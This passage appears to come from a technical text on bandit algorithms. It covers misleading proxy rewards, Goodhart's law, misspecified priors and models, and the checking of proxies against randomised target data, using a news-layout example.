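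### Following the posterior

In the original example, suppose the service has shown layouts 1 and 2 to 1,000 visitors each and recorded 300 and 250 clicks. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(301, 701) and Beta(251, 751), with means of about 0.300 and 0.250 and standard deviations of about 0.014 each. The difference between the click rates therefore has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Zero is 2.5 standard deviations below that mean, so the probability that layout 2 has the higher click rate is about 0.6 per cent.

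Thompson sampling would now show layout 2 to at most about six of the next 1,000 visitors. After 100 plays of each layout, with the same observed click rates, it would have chosen layout 2 with a probability of about 22 per cent. By the time layout 1 has 10,000 plays, that probability has fallen to about 0.04 per cent.

Of the first 1,000 visitors to each layout, about 40 will stay for 60 days with layout 1 and about 100 with layout 2. These visitors provide much stronger evidence about which layout retains more users than about which gets more clicks. If the algorithm updated on retention, the posterior probability that layout 1 was better would be less than one in a million.

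The posterior on clicks does not reveal this error. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed clicks, which depends only on the click rates. If layout 1 retained 12 per cent of its visitors instead of 4, the same clicks would produce the same posterior. The model would also pass standard checks of fit, because the clicks are independent yes-or-no events with fixed rates, as it assumes.

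More data or a better algorithm can't solve this. Ao and colleagues prove that for any procedure that uses only proxy rewards, there are two possible worlds with identically distributed proxy rewards but different best arms. The procedure chooses each arm with the same probability in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. For the news service, layout 1 could retain 4 per cent of visitors in one world and 12 per cent in the other. The theorem allows any amount of bias, but an operator who knows from other evidence that the biases differ by less than the target gaps can exclude one of the two worlds.

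### Why exploration does not help

Thompson sampling's draws vary only because of uncertainty about the click rates, so their randomness is not a reliable safeguard against a misspecified reward. It gives apparently inferior arms another chance at first, but as click data accumulate, the draws for layout 2 almost never exceed those for layout 1, even if the operator remains completely uncertain about retention.

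Upper-confidence-bound algorithms such as UCB1 explore by a fixed rule instead of at random, but they also converge on layout 1. In round t, UCB1 adds a margin of √(2 · ln t / n) to the average reward of an arm that has been played n times. This margin grows slowly while an arm goes unplayed, so UCB1 keeps returning to layout 2, but less and less often.

A designer could instead include an unknown bias for each arm in the model. Suppose that the target values and the biases have independent standard normal priors, and that the algorithm has learned that two arms' proxy means are exactly 1 apart. The arm with the lower proxy mean then has a 31 per cent chance of being better on the target. Thompson sampling on this model would continue to play that arm in 31 per cent of rounds indefinitely, because further proxy rewards cannot separate the target from the bias. Although the posterior would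 represent the uncertainty correctly, always playing the arm with the higher proxy mean would do better on average.

### Choosing among many arms

With many arms, the arm with the highest proxy mean probably has a favourable bias. Suppose each arm's target value and bias are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the algorithm has learned every proxy mean exactly. The table gives averages over such draws, in standard deviations of the target value, each rounded separately.

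| Arms | Target value of the best arm | Proxy mean of the chosen arm | Target value of the chosen arm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

These figures follow from a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If a proxy equals a normally distributed target plus independent normal noise, and both have mean zero, then the expected target value at a given proxy value ν is

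ν · Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + Var(b)).

If the target values and the errors are independent standard normal draws, an arm with proxy mean ν has an expected target value of ν/2. The best arm's expected target value is m_K, the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Each proxy mean has variance 2, so the highest one averages √2 · m_K, and the arm that has it has an expected target value of half that, or about 0.71 · m_K. Choosing the arm with the highest proxy mean therefore loses about 0.29 · m_K on average.

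As the operator adds arms, the chosen arm improves but falls further short of the best arm. It is still far better than a random arm, whose expected value is zero. If the proxy and the target have correlation r, the shortfall is (1 − r) · m_K. The table corresponds to r = 0.71. With r = 0.9, the shortfalls would be 0.15, 0.25 and 0.32.

The chosen arm's proxy mean is also, on average, higher than its true mean. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this gap between the estimated and actual value of the option that looks best. They considered estimation errors, but the arithmetic is the same for biases drawn once per arm. Their published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. When the true values are equal, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. When the true values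 are 1 apart, it is on average 0.54 too high, and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. At a spacing of 2, these figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. Playing the arms more often eventually removes a bandit's estimation errors, but not the biases.

### Goodhart's law

The selection effect is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

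The table above shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is apparently the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian estimates can allow for the error, but that these estimates are trustworthy only if the model includes the true process as a possibility. Even a correct Bayesian adjustment may not improve the choice of arm. In the example with equal variances, the adjustment halves every proxy mean, which removes the disappointment but keeps the ranking, so the same arm wins. To change the winner, the operator must know something that distinguishes the arms, such as which proxies are less reliable.

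Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values where the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. The designers may have fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, or the relationship may change at the extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, even though extra length adds nothing beyond some point.

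Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. A layout that opened an article whenever a visitor scrolled past it would raise recorded clicks in the same way.

In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own goals respond to the measure. Once publishers learn that the news service promotes whatever gets clicks, they may write more misleading headlines. Both click rates and retention rates can then change during the run, which also breaks the theorems' assumption of fixed reward distributions.

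### When a few errors are very large

With normally distributed biases, adding arms always raised the expected value of the chosen arm. This need not hold if a few arms have very large errors. Suppose the target values are standard normal as before, and each arm has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that adds 10 to its proxy mean, while arms without the fault have no bias. Among 10 arms, at least one is faulty about 10 per cent of the time, and the chosen arm has an expected target value of 1.39. Among 100 arms, at least one is faulty 63 per cent of the time, and the expected value falls to 1.09, even though the best available arm is much better than the best of 10.

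If the faults varied widely in size, the algorithm would tend to choose the arm with the largest fault, whose target value is on average no better than a random arm's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a limiting version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. The paper considers the expected target value of all options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this expected value approaches the average over all options. If the error is independent of the target and has a very light tail, like a normal distribution's, and the target has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

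How much an extreme proxy value reveals about the target depends on how quickly large errors become less likely. If the density of errors of size x follows a power law proportional to x^(−3.5), an error of 101 is about 97 per cent as likely as one of 100. A proxy value of 101 is then nearly as compatible with a target value of 0 as with a target value of 1, so it provides almost no information about the target. With standard normal errors, an error of 101 is vastly less likely than one of 100, so a high target value is a much better explanation of a high proxy value.

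Heavy-tailed errors can make a proxy unreliable for selection even when it is almost perfectly correlated with the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated what happens when the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent errors follow this power law. The errors were small enough overall that the proxy and target had a correlation of about 0.99999. As selection on the proxy became stricter, the expected target value first rose, then fell sharply back to its level without selection.

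El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for when further selection may do harm. If the proxy and the target have correlation ρ, the risk begins when the selected fraction falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1). This threshold is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. By this rule, selecting the top 1 per cent safely, which is roughly as strict as choosing one arm out of 100, requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule isn't universal. In one of their examples where the target also followed a power law, harm began only at far stricter selection. When the target had the heavier tail, the proxy remained an excellent guide at the extremes.

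### When bias is related to the target

Most of these results assume that the bias is independent of the target. A sensational layout might attract clicks precisely because it serves readers badly, which would make high bias and low retention go together. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed such dependence. When target and bias are jointly normal with mean zero, the expected target value among options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

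m · (Var(μ) + Cov(μ, b)) / Var(ν).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the target varies more than the bias, which makes this expression positive. Selection then keeps raising the expected target value, even though the correlation between proxy and target among the selected options tends to zero.

If the bias varies more than the target, a strong negative covariance between the two can make the expression negative. With variances of 1 for the target and 4 for the bias, and a covariance of −1.5, the expected target value falls by 0.25 for each additional unit of proxy reward. Choosing arms by the proxy then does worse than choosing at random, even with no heavy tail. The expression's numerator is the covariance between proxy and target across the arms, which is negative for the news service's three layouts.

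Heavy-tailed errors are also more dangerous when they depend on the target value. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, options with low target values are more likely to have large errors, and selecting on the proxy drives the expected target value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected target value falls without limit, even though the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of the target. Checking the proxy's average error at each level would not reveal the problem, because the errors differ between levels only in their tails.

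Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two real proxies, both language-model reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the target, and they note that this is probably not true in practice. Click rates and other bounded rewards can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but with a finite set of arms a few outliers can still decide which arm is chosen, as the example with a 1 per cent fault rate shows.

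## When the reward is right but the model of it is wrong

Suppose the news service could tell at once whether a visitor would stay for 60 days, and used retention instead of clicks as the reward. Proxy regret and true regret would then be the same. The algorithm could still settle on the wrong layout if its model were misspecified, either in the prior or in the likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible reward for fixed parameters. This differs from arm-dependent proxy bias because the rewards now contain the information needed to find the best arm. The algorithm can use that information only if it plays the relevant arms and its model can represent their rewards.

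### Wrong priors

When each arm has its own prior, data usually correct a bad prior. A Beta(α, β) prior carries about as much weight as α + β earlier visitors. Suppose the service starts layout 2 at Beta(4, 96), which has a mean of 0.04, when its actual retention rate is 0.10. About 4 per cent of the first draws exceed 0.08, the rate of layout 3, so the algorithm keeps trying layout 2. After about 200 plays, the posterior mean of layout 2 passes 0.08. A Beta(400, 9600) prior has the same mean, but layout 2 would then need 20,000 plays for its posterior mean to pass 0.08. The algorithm would not make that many in a run of 100,000 rounds, because draws from this prior almost never exceed 0.08.

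A broad prior on separate arms does no lasting harm, since Agrawal and Goyal's bounds for Thompson sampling with uniform priors hold for any true success rates. Russo and Van Roy's bound is on regret averaged over the prior, so it does not guarantee low regret for every set of true rates.

A prior that rules out the truth can cause a constant loss per round. Suppose the service knows that layout 3 has a retention rate of 0.08, but doesn't know that the rate for layout 2, which is new, is 0.10. If the prior gives no probability to a rate above 0.07 for layout 2, no draw ever favours it. The algorithm never plays layout 2, so the posterior for that layout never changes, and the service loses 0.02 retained visitors per round, or 2,000 over the run.

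A small prior probability on the truth is enough if the run is long enough. If the prior probability that layout 2 is better is δ, the algorithm first tries it after 1/δ rounds on average. If one trial were enough to reveal the rate, a δ of one in a thousand would mean losing about 20 retained visitors during the wait. When δ is one in a million, about 90 per cent of runs end before the first trial. In practice, learning a layout's rate takes hundreds of trials, so the wait is longer.

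Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied the short runs in which this matters. They give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new user leaves. Their theorem compares Thompson sampling under the right prior with Thompson sampling under a wrong one, on tasks that nature draws from the right prior. The two expected total rewards differ by at most

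2 · T² · TV · B.

TV is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst arms' means. The proof has three steps.

1. Thompson sampling chooses an arm from a single posterior draw. After the same history, its choice probabilities under the two priors therefore differ by at most the distance between the two posteriors.
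2. Averaged over histories, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors. Over T rounds, the probability that the two versions part ways is at most 2 · T · TV.
3. A run in which they part ways loses at most B · T.

With 10 rounds, a distance of 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 units of reward out of a possible 10. With the news service's 100,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance is above 0.000005.

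Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed pairs of priors for which the loss is about T² · TV/2, so no general bound can avoid the squared horizon. The construction needs far more arms than rounds. They point out that bounds of order √(K · T) are uninformative in that regime, so the construction doesn't contradict them. For three layouts and a long run, the bounds from uniform priors are more useful.

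An operator who faces many similar short tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks of 10 rounds with six arms, whose mean rewards were strongly correlated within two groups of three. Thompson sampling did poorly with a standard prior that ignored these correlations. Learning the prior's means helped, but also learning its correlations brought performance close to that of the correct prior after about 5,000 exploration tasks.

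### Understated noise

A likelihood can be wrong even when each arm has its own parameters. Retention is a yes-or-no outcome, so its mean determines its whole distribution, and there is little to get wrong if visitors behave independently. But a model of revenue per visitor also needs an assumed variance, which can be wrong.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, analysed what happens to KL-UCB when the assumed variance is too low. KL-UCB is an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that, like Thompson sampling, achieves the lowest possible logarithmic regret when its model is correct. For normally distributed rewards, its expected regret can grow like a power T^r if the best arm's variance exceeds the assumed one, and r approaches 1 as the discrepancy grows. The extra regret comes from runs in which the best arm's first few rewards are unusually low, so the algorithm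 underestimates that arm and rarely plays it again.

A rough calculation shows how regret grows when the algorithm assumes too small a variance. Let s² be the assumed variance and v the actual variance of the best arm. Early rewards can be low enough to keep the algorithm away from the best arm for most of the run. The probability of this is about 1/T under the assumed variance, but about T^(−s²/v) under the actual variance. Such a run loses an amount proportional to T, so these runs add about T^(1 − s²/v) to expected regret. If the actual variance is twice the assumed one, this is √T. If it is only 10 per cent higher, the exponent is about 0.09, and T^0.09 is less than 3 at 100,000 rounds, compared with 11.5 for ln T. Even a slight understatement of the variance turns logarithmic regret into polynomial regret, but the difference may appear only in runs far longer than any real deployment.

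The polynomial result is for KL-UCB, but Fan and Glynn show that Thompson sampling has the same underlying weakness. Even with a correct model, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x for nearly all continuous reward distributions. For upper-confidence-bound algorithms, they propose multiplying exploration by 1 + b, which makes the probability fall like x^(−(1+b)) and leaves a margin for error in the assumed variance. By the rough calculation above, doubling exploration would cover an actual variance up to twice the assumed one.

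Dependence between successive rewards causes a similar problem. If a newsletter brings the service loyal readers one hour and casual readers the next, an algorithm that treats visitors as independent overestimates how much evidence each group provides.

A wrong reward model matters less in shorter runs. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, studied runs too short to identify the best arm with confidence and found that Thompson sampling's regret changes gradually as the assumed reward distribution moves away from the actual one.

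### Models that share parameters across arms

When there are many arms, operators often use a model in which the arms share parameters, so that playing one arm provides information about others. In a linear bandit, for example, the model assumes that an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the algorithm learns the weights. Because the arms share parameters, an error in the estimate for one arm can also spread to others.

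Suppose the three layouts show 4, 8 and 12 recommended articles, and the service models retention as a straight-line function of that number. The actual retention rates are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08, which do not lie on a line. In each round, Thompson sampling draws an intercept and a slope, then plays layout 3 if the slope is positive and layout 1 if it is negative. It therefore never plays layout 2, which has the highest retention rate.

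The algorithm's data therefore come only from layouts 1 and 3. The line through their rates slopes upwards, so the algorithm settles on layout 3, losing 0.02 per visitor, or about 2,000 over the run. The posterior doesn't reveal the error, because the line fits both layouts the algorithm has tried. The line predicts a rate of 0.06 for layout 2, and the algorithm never collects the data that would contradict this.

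The best-fitting line for all three layouts runs through 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and misses each rate by 0.02. The loss equals T · ε, where ε is this approximation error. This shows that the penalty of the same order in the bound from *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* is not just a weakness of the proof. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) cites earlier theorems showing that LinUCB, the upper-confidence-bound method for linear models, loses an amount proportional to T · ε on some sets of arms. In the contextual setting, even a modified version that is given the size of the error cannot always avoid linear regret.

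A richer model reduces the penalty by shrinking ε. For the news service, adding a squared term to the line removes the penalty, since three parameters can reproduce any three rates. *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* describes a general version for smooth reward functions. The linear model uses a set of basis functions, with more of them for longer runs, so that the error is of order 1/√T. The penalty T · ε then grows only like √T. For very smooth functions, the required number of basis functions grows like a power of ln T, so the model stays small enough to learn.

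Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, simulated a model that was too simple in a different way. The algorithm chose a number, such as a price, and assumed the reward was a quadratic function of it with a single peak. In one simulation, the actual function had a dip where the peak should have been. Over 50 runs, the algorithm's most probable parameter values did not converge to one point, and its average loss per round levelled off above zero. Dai nevertheless describes the loss as fairly robust compared with a correct model's, so misspecified parameters do not always lead to disastrous decisions.

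### Badly wrong values, right choice

Thompson sampling only needs to identify the best arm, so large errors in the estimated rewards may be harmless. Banerjee and Gopalan illustrate this with two arms whose mean rewards are 20 and 18. The model has a single parameter θ and assumes that the rewards are 3θ and θ. Fitting θ to arm 1 alone gives about 6.7, fitting it to arm 2 alone gives 18, and fitting it to both gives a value in between. All these values are positive, so the model always correctly ranks arm 1 first. Yet for any θ, the model's estimate for at least one arm is off by 8.5 or more, which is over four times the gap between the arms.

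If the rewards were 18 and 20 instead, θ would lie between 6 and 20. The model would still rank arm 1 first, and the algorithm would lose 2 per round indefinitely. The approximation errors in the two cases are similar, 8.5 and 10.5, so the size of the error does not determine whether the algorithm succeeds.

Banerjee and Gopalan found the exact condition under which a linear model fitted by least squares to the arms' true means always ranks the best arm first, however often the algorithm has played each arm. In a model with d parameters, each group of d arms whose features are enough to determine the parameters has one solution that reproduces those arms' true means. The fit is guaranteed to rank the best arm first only if all these solutions do. This condition is also sufficient, because every fit is a weighted average of the solutions.

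The news service's straight line fails the test. The lines through layouts 1 and 2 and through layouts 1 and 3 both rise, so layout 3 ranks first. The line through layouts 2 and 3 falls, so layout 1 ranks first.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, when the condition holds, LinUCB and an ε-greedy rule have regret of order √T, however large the approximation error. The ε-greedy rule plays a random arm with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise plays the arm with the highest estimate. They prove a similar result for contextual bandits, but none of these theorems covers Thompson sampling. With a weak prior and a normal linear model, Thompson sampling centres its draws on much the same estimates, so the condition is a reasonable guide, but a proof would have to account for the spread of the draws. The condition depends on the true means, so an operator can check it only after trying enough of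 the arms.

### Two wrong models and two arms

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does in the simplest case. There are two arms, whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and two models, A and B, each of which predicts a mean reward for both arms. In each round the algorithm draws one model from the posterior and plays the arm with the higher predicted mean. If both models predict a higher mean for the same arm, the algorithm plays that arm forever, whether or not it is the better one. The interesting cases are those in which model A predicts a higher mean for arm 1 and model B for arm 2.

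Write m_i for the true mean of arm i, and A_i and B_i for the two predictions. Each play of arm i changes the log-odds of model A against model B by an expected amount

L_i = ½ · [(m_i − B_i)² − (m_i − A_i)²].

L_i is positive when model A predicts arm i more accurately. The signs of L_1 and L_2 determine the long-run behaviour. The examples below use invented predictions for arms with true means of 1.0 and 0.8, so each play of arm 2 adds 0.2 to the regret.

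| Regime | Model A's predictions | Model B's predictions | L_1, L_2 | Long-run play | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.50, −0.32 | Arm 1 or arm 2, by chance | 0 or 0.2 |
| Uniform dominance | 2.0, 0.0 | 0.85, 0.95 | −0.49, −0.31 | Arm 2 | 0.2 |
| Self-defeating | 2.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.8 | −0.50, 0.50 | Each arm half the time | 0.1 |

In the self-confirming case, each model is accurate about the arm it ranks higher and underestimates the reward of the other. Playing arm 1 raises the posterior probability of model A, which leads to more plays of arm 1, and the same happens with arm 2 and model B. Chance in the early rounds determines which model the posterior settles on, and if it is model B, the algorithm incurs regret of 0.2 per round from then on.

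Under uniform dominance, one model predicts both arms better than the other, and the posterior converges on it. Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for this regime, which assumes that the dominant model favours the better arm. That assumption fails in the table, where model B's estimate of each mean is off by only 0.15 but the model ranks the arms wrongly. Model A ranks them correctly despite being much less accurate.

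In the self-defeating case, each model is exactly right about the arm it does not favour and overrates its favourite by 1. Suppose the models start with equal probability, the algorithm plays arm 1, and the reward is the average of 1.0. The log-odds of model A fall by 0.5, and its probability drops from 50 to 38 per cent. The algorithm then becomes more likely to play arm 2, where an average reward of 0.8 raises the log-odds by 0.5 again. The posterior never settles. In the long run the log-odds have no average tendency to rise or fall, so the share q of rounds that go to arm 1 must satisfy

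q · L_1 + (1 − q) · L_2 = 0.

Here q is one half, and the average loss is 0.1 per round.

Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that is learning how demand depends on price. The firm considers a high-demand model, which favours a high price, and a low-demand model, which favours a low one. If both models understate how strongly customers react to price, the firm can sell less than either predicts at the high price, which supports the low-demand model, and more than either predicts at the low price, which supports the high-demand model. The firm may then switch between the two prices indefinitely, even though the demand curve never changes. If both models overstate the reaction, the firm eventually settles on one price.

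More rounds do not solve the problem in any of the table's three cases, but adding a third model with the correct means of 1.0 and 0.8 would, because the posterior would then come to favour arm 1. Dai and colleagues note that the posterior normally converges to the true model when that model is among the candidates and the data can identify it, and that lasting mixture is characteristic of misspecification. But constantly shifting play does not prove that the model is wrong, since Han found that shares can also fail to settle when two arms are tied.

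### Telling the two faults apart

An operator can tell a wrong model from a wrong reward by comparing, for each arm, the model's predicted reward, the average recorded reward and the average target outcome. The averages should come from visitors assigned to layouts at random, because the algorithm's own data may omit the arm that matters. The table gives these values for layouts 1, 2 and 3 when the service uses the straight-line model with each reward.

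| Reward | Predicted | Recorded | Retention | Final choice | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.08 | Layout 3 | Model |
| Clicks | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.08 | Layout 1 | Reward |

With retention as the reward, the model's prediction for layout 2 is 0.04 too low. If the service showed that layout to 1,000 random visitors, the discrepancy would be about four standard errors. Adding a squared term to the model and collecting more retention data would then lead the algorithm to layout 2.

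With clicks as the reward, the straight line happens to fit all three rates exactly, so neither a richer model nor another million clicks would change the choice. An operator who compared the two systems by model fit would prefer the one that retains the fewest visitors.

The same limit applies to guarantees based on prediction accuracy. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior and likelihood with a sequence model, which predicts the next outcome from earlier ones and from information such as an article's headline. Its version of Thompson sampling uses this model to fill in unseen outcomes, then treats the completed data as its posterior draw. The paper proves that the model's prediction loss on historical data controls the algorithm's prior-averaged regret, so an operator can assess this kind of model error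 before launch.

Thompson sampling needs a model that does more than predict the next outcome accurately. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. Both have a one-half probability of heads on the first toss, but after that toss, every later result of the second coin is known, while the fair coin is as unpredictable as before. A model must therefore predict whole sequences well for the algorithm to account for how much further plays would reduce its uncertainty. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the outcome the model predicts, so a model trained on clicks would limit only the regret in clicks.

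A system can have both the wrong reward and a wrong model of that reward, and then the order in which the operator fixes them matters. Suppose the service used clicks as its reward and began with an overconfident prior that kept the algorithm on layout 2. Correcting the prior alone would move visitors to layout 1 and cut retention from 10 to 4 per cent. The operator should therefore check the reward against the target before improving the model of the reward.

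## Testing a proxy before launch

An operator can often detect a misleading proxy before any algorithm learns from it. The test requires data from randomly assigned arms and has five steps, done in a fixed order.

1. Write down the target outcome, including the date on which it counts and how to treat missing records.
2. Collect a log in which users receive arms at random, and wait until their target outcomes have arrived.
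3. Compare the arms' mean proxy rewards with their mean target outcomes, and stop if the proxy favours the wrong arm.
4. Check whether the proxy carries enough signal for the algorithm to learn from it in the time available.
5. Only then estimate how much the new policy would improve the target.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol of this kind at the online marketplace Thumbtack. It covers bandits that choose which message to send each user, where the target is a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, that takes weeks to appear. The protocol checks whether the proxy agrees with the target, whether the problem needs a contextual bandit, whether the bandit can learn from the proxy, whether the estimate of the bandit's value is sound, and how long the delays will postpone a trustworthy result. The checks come from earlier work, and the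 main contribution is their order. Agreement with the target comes first because, if the proxy favors the messages that do worse on the target, a bandit that learns quickly does harm sooner.

### Why correlation across users is the wrong test

A common shortcut is to check whether users with a high proxy reward also tend to have a good target outcome. Suppose the news service shows each layout to 1,000 random visitors and gets the results below. The split between clickers and non-clickers is invented, but the totals match the rates in the running example.

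| Layout | Clicked | Clickers retained | Did not click | Non-clickers retained | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 24 (8%) | 700 | 16 (2%) | 40 |
| 2 | 250 | 55 (22%) | 750 | 45 (6%) | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 |
| Total | 750 | 119 (16%) | 2,250 | 101 (4%) | 220 |

Visitors who click are about three and a half times as likely to stay as those who don't, and clickers are also more likely to stay within each layout. Yet layout 1, which gets the most clicks, retains the fewest visitors. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises a proxy that correlates positively with the outcome but worsens the outcome. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses the paradox for medical treatments. The correlation can arise because keen readers click more and return more, but layout 1 attracts extra clicks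 without making readers keener.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. He required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). His main operational condition is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. Once the analyst knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the patient's treatment should not help predict the true endpoint.

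For a yes-or-no proxy such as a click, this condition ties the two rankings together. If clickers stay at the same rate s_1 under every layout and non-clickers at the same rate s_0, then

μ_a = s_0 + (s_1 − s_0) · ν_a.

If s_1 is greater than s_0, more clicks mean more retained visitors, and true regret is (s_1 − s_0) times proxy regret. With the pooled rates from the table, the formula predicts retention of 7.9, 7.3 and 6.8 per cent for layouts 1, 2 and 3, but the actual rates are 4, 10 and 8 per cent. The condition fails because clickers' retention ranges from 8 per cent under layout 1 to 22 per cent under layout 2. For a score with many possible values, the condition alone doesn't guarantee the right ranking, since arms with the same average score can have different score distributions.

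Heart medicine provides a well-documented example of a proxy that failed. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, so doctors hoped that drugs which suppress them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomised only patients whose extra beats one of its drugs had already suppressed. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of 730 patients (7.7 per cent) on encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0 per cent) on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial, but a bandit rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have kept selecting the drugs.

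Medical statisticians therefore distinguish two levels of evidence. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with a better surrogate value have a better outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast-cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning that a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed at surgery after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a later event such as relapse or death. Across the trials, however, the treatments' effects on response explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on event-free survival.

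A bandit chooses treatments, so the operator needs the second kind of evidence. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that patient-level association alone is not sufficient.

### The randomised log

The operator should define the target, including the retention window, before looking at the log, because anyone who chooses the window afterwards can pick one that makes the proxy look good. Random assignment ensures enough plays of every arm and keeps the groups of users comparable. A contextual bandit sends different users to different arms, so a difference between two arms' averages in its log may come from differences between their users.

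With 1,000 visitors per layout, the retention gap between layouts 1 and 2 is about 5.3 standard errors, enough to show that clicks rank them wrongly. The gap between layouts 2 and 3 is only 1.6 standard errors, and the service would need about 3,700 visitors per layout to raise it to three. Even the smaller test is worth running. Randomly assigning 3,000 visitors loses about 80 retained visitors compared with always showing layout 2 and requires a 60-day wait, whereas Thompson sampling on clicks would lose about 5,870 over the full run.

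An operator who has such a log may not need the proxy. If the same three layouts will stay in use, the service can show everyone the layout with the best measured retention. The proxy is worth testing if the service will keep adding layouts, if the best layout differs between visitors, or if the log is too small to tell the better layouts apart.

### Comparing the arms

To check alignment, Lee and colleagues rank the arms once by mean proxy reward and once by mean target outcome, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the news service it is −0.5. Their rule is to stop if the correlation is clearly negative, and otherwise to run a live test and flag any doubt.

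A test of the rule used simulated data with five arms, whose target rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.30. Each user's proxy was the target outcome plus noise and a bias that was largest for the worst arm. The correlation between proxy and target was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across arms. The policy that maximised the proxy always chose the worst arm, whose rate of 0.10 is 50 per cent below the average for random choice and 67 per cent below the best arm's rate. In a control simulation, the bias favoured the better arms. The user-level correlation was +0.80, too close to the first result to distinguish the two cases, but the arm-level correlation was +1.0 and the policy chose the best arm.

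Lee and colleagues had built the paradox into those data, so they also produced it on public data through a routine modelling choice. In the covertype dataset, each patch of forest belongs to one of seven types. They treated each type as an arm, with a target outcome of 1 when the chosen type was correct, and used a classifier's confidence as the proxy. They trained the classifier with extra weight on rare types, a common remedy for unbalanced data. Each type's weight was (1/π_k)^γ, where π_k is the type's share of the data, so a larger γ favours rare types more.

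With γ = 0, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 50 per cent more accurate than the best fixed arm. It was 27 per cent less accurate with γ = 2 and 83 per cent less with γ = 4. As γ rose from 0 to 4 in steps of one, the arm-level correlation fell from +1.0 to +0.64, +0.21, −0.14 and −0.82. The user-level correlation was still +0.32 at γ = 2 and +0.05 at γ = 3.

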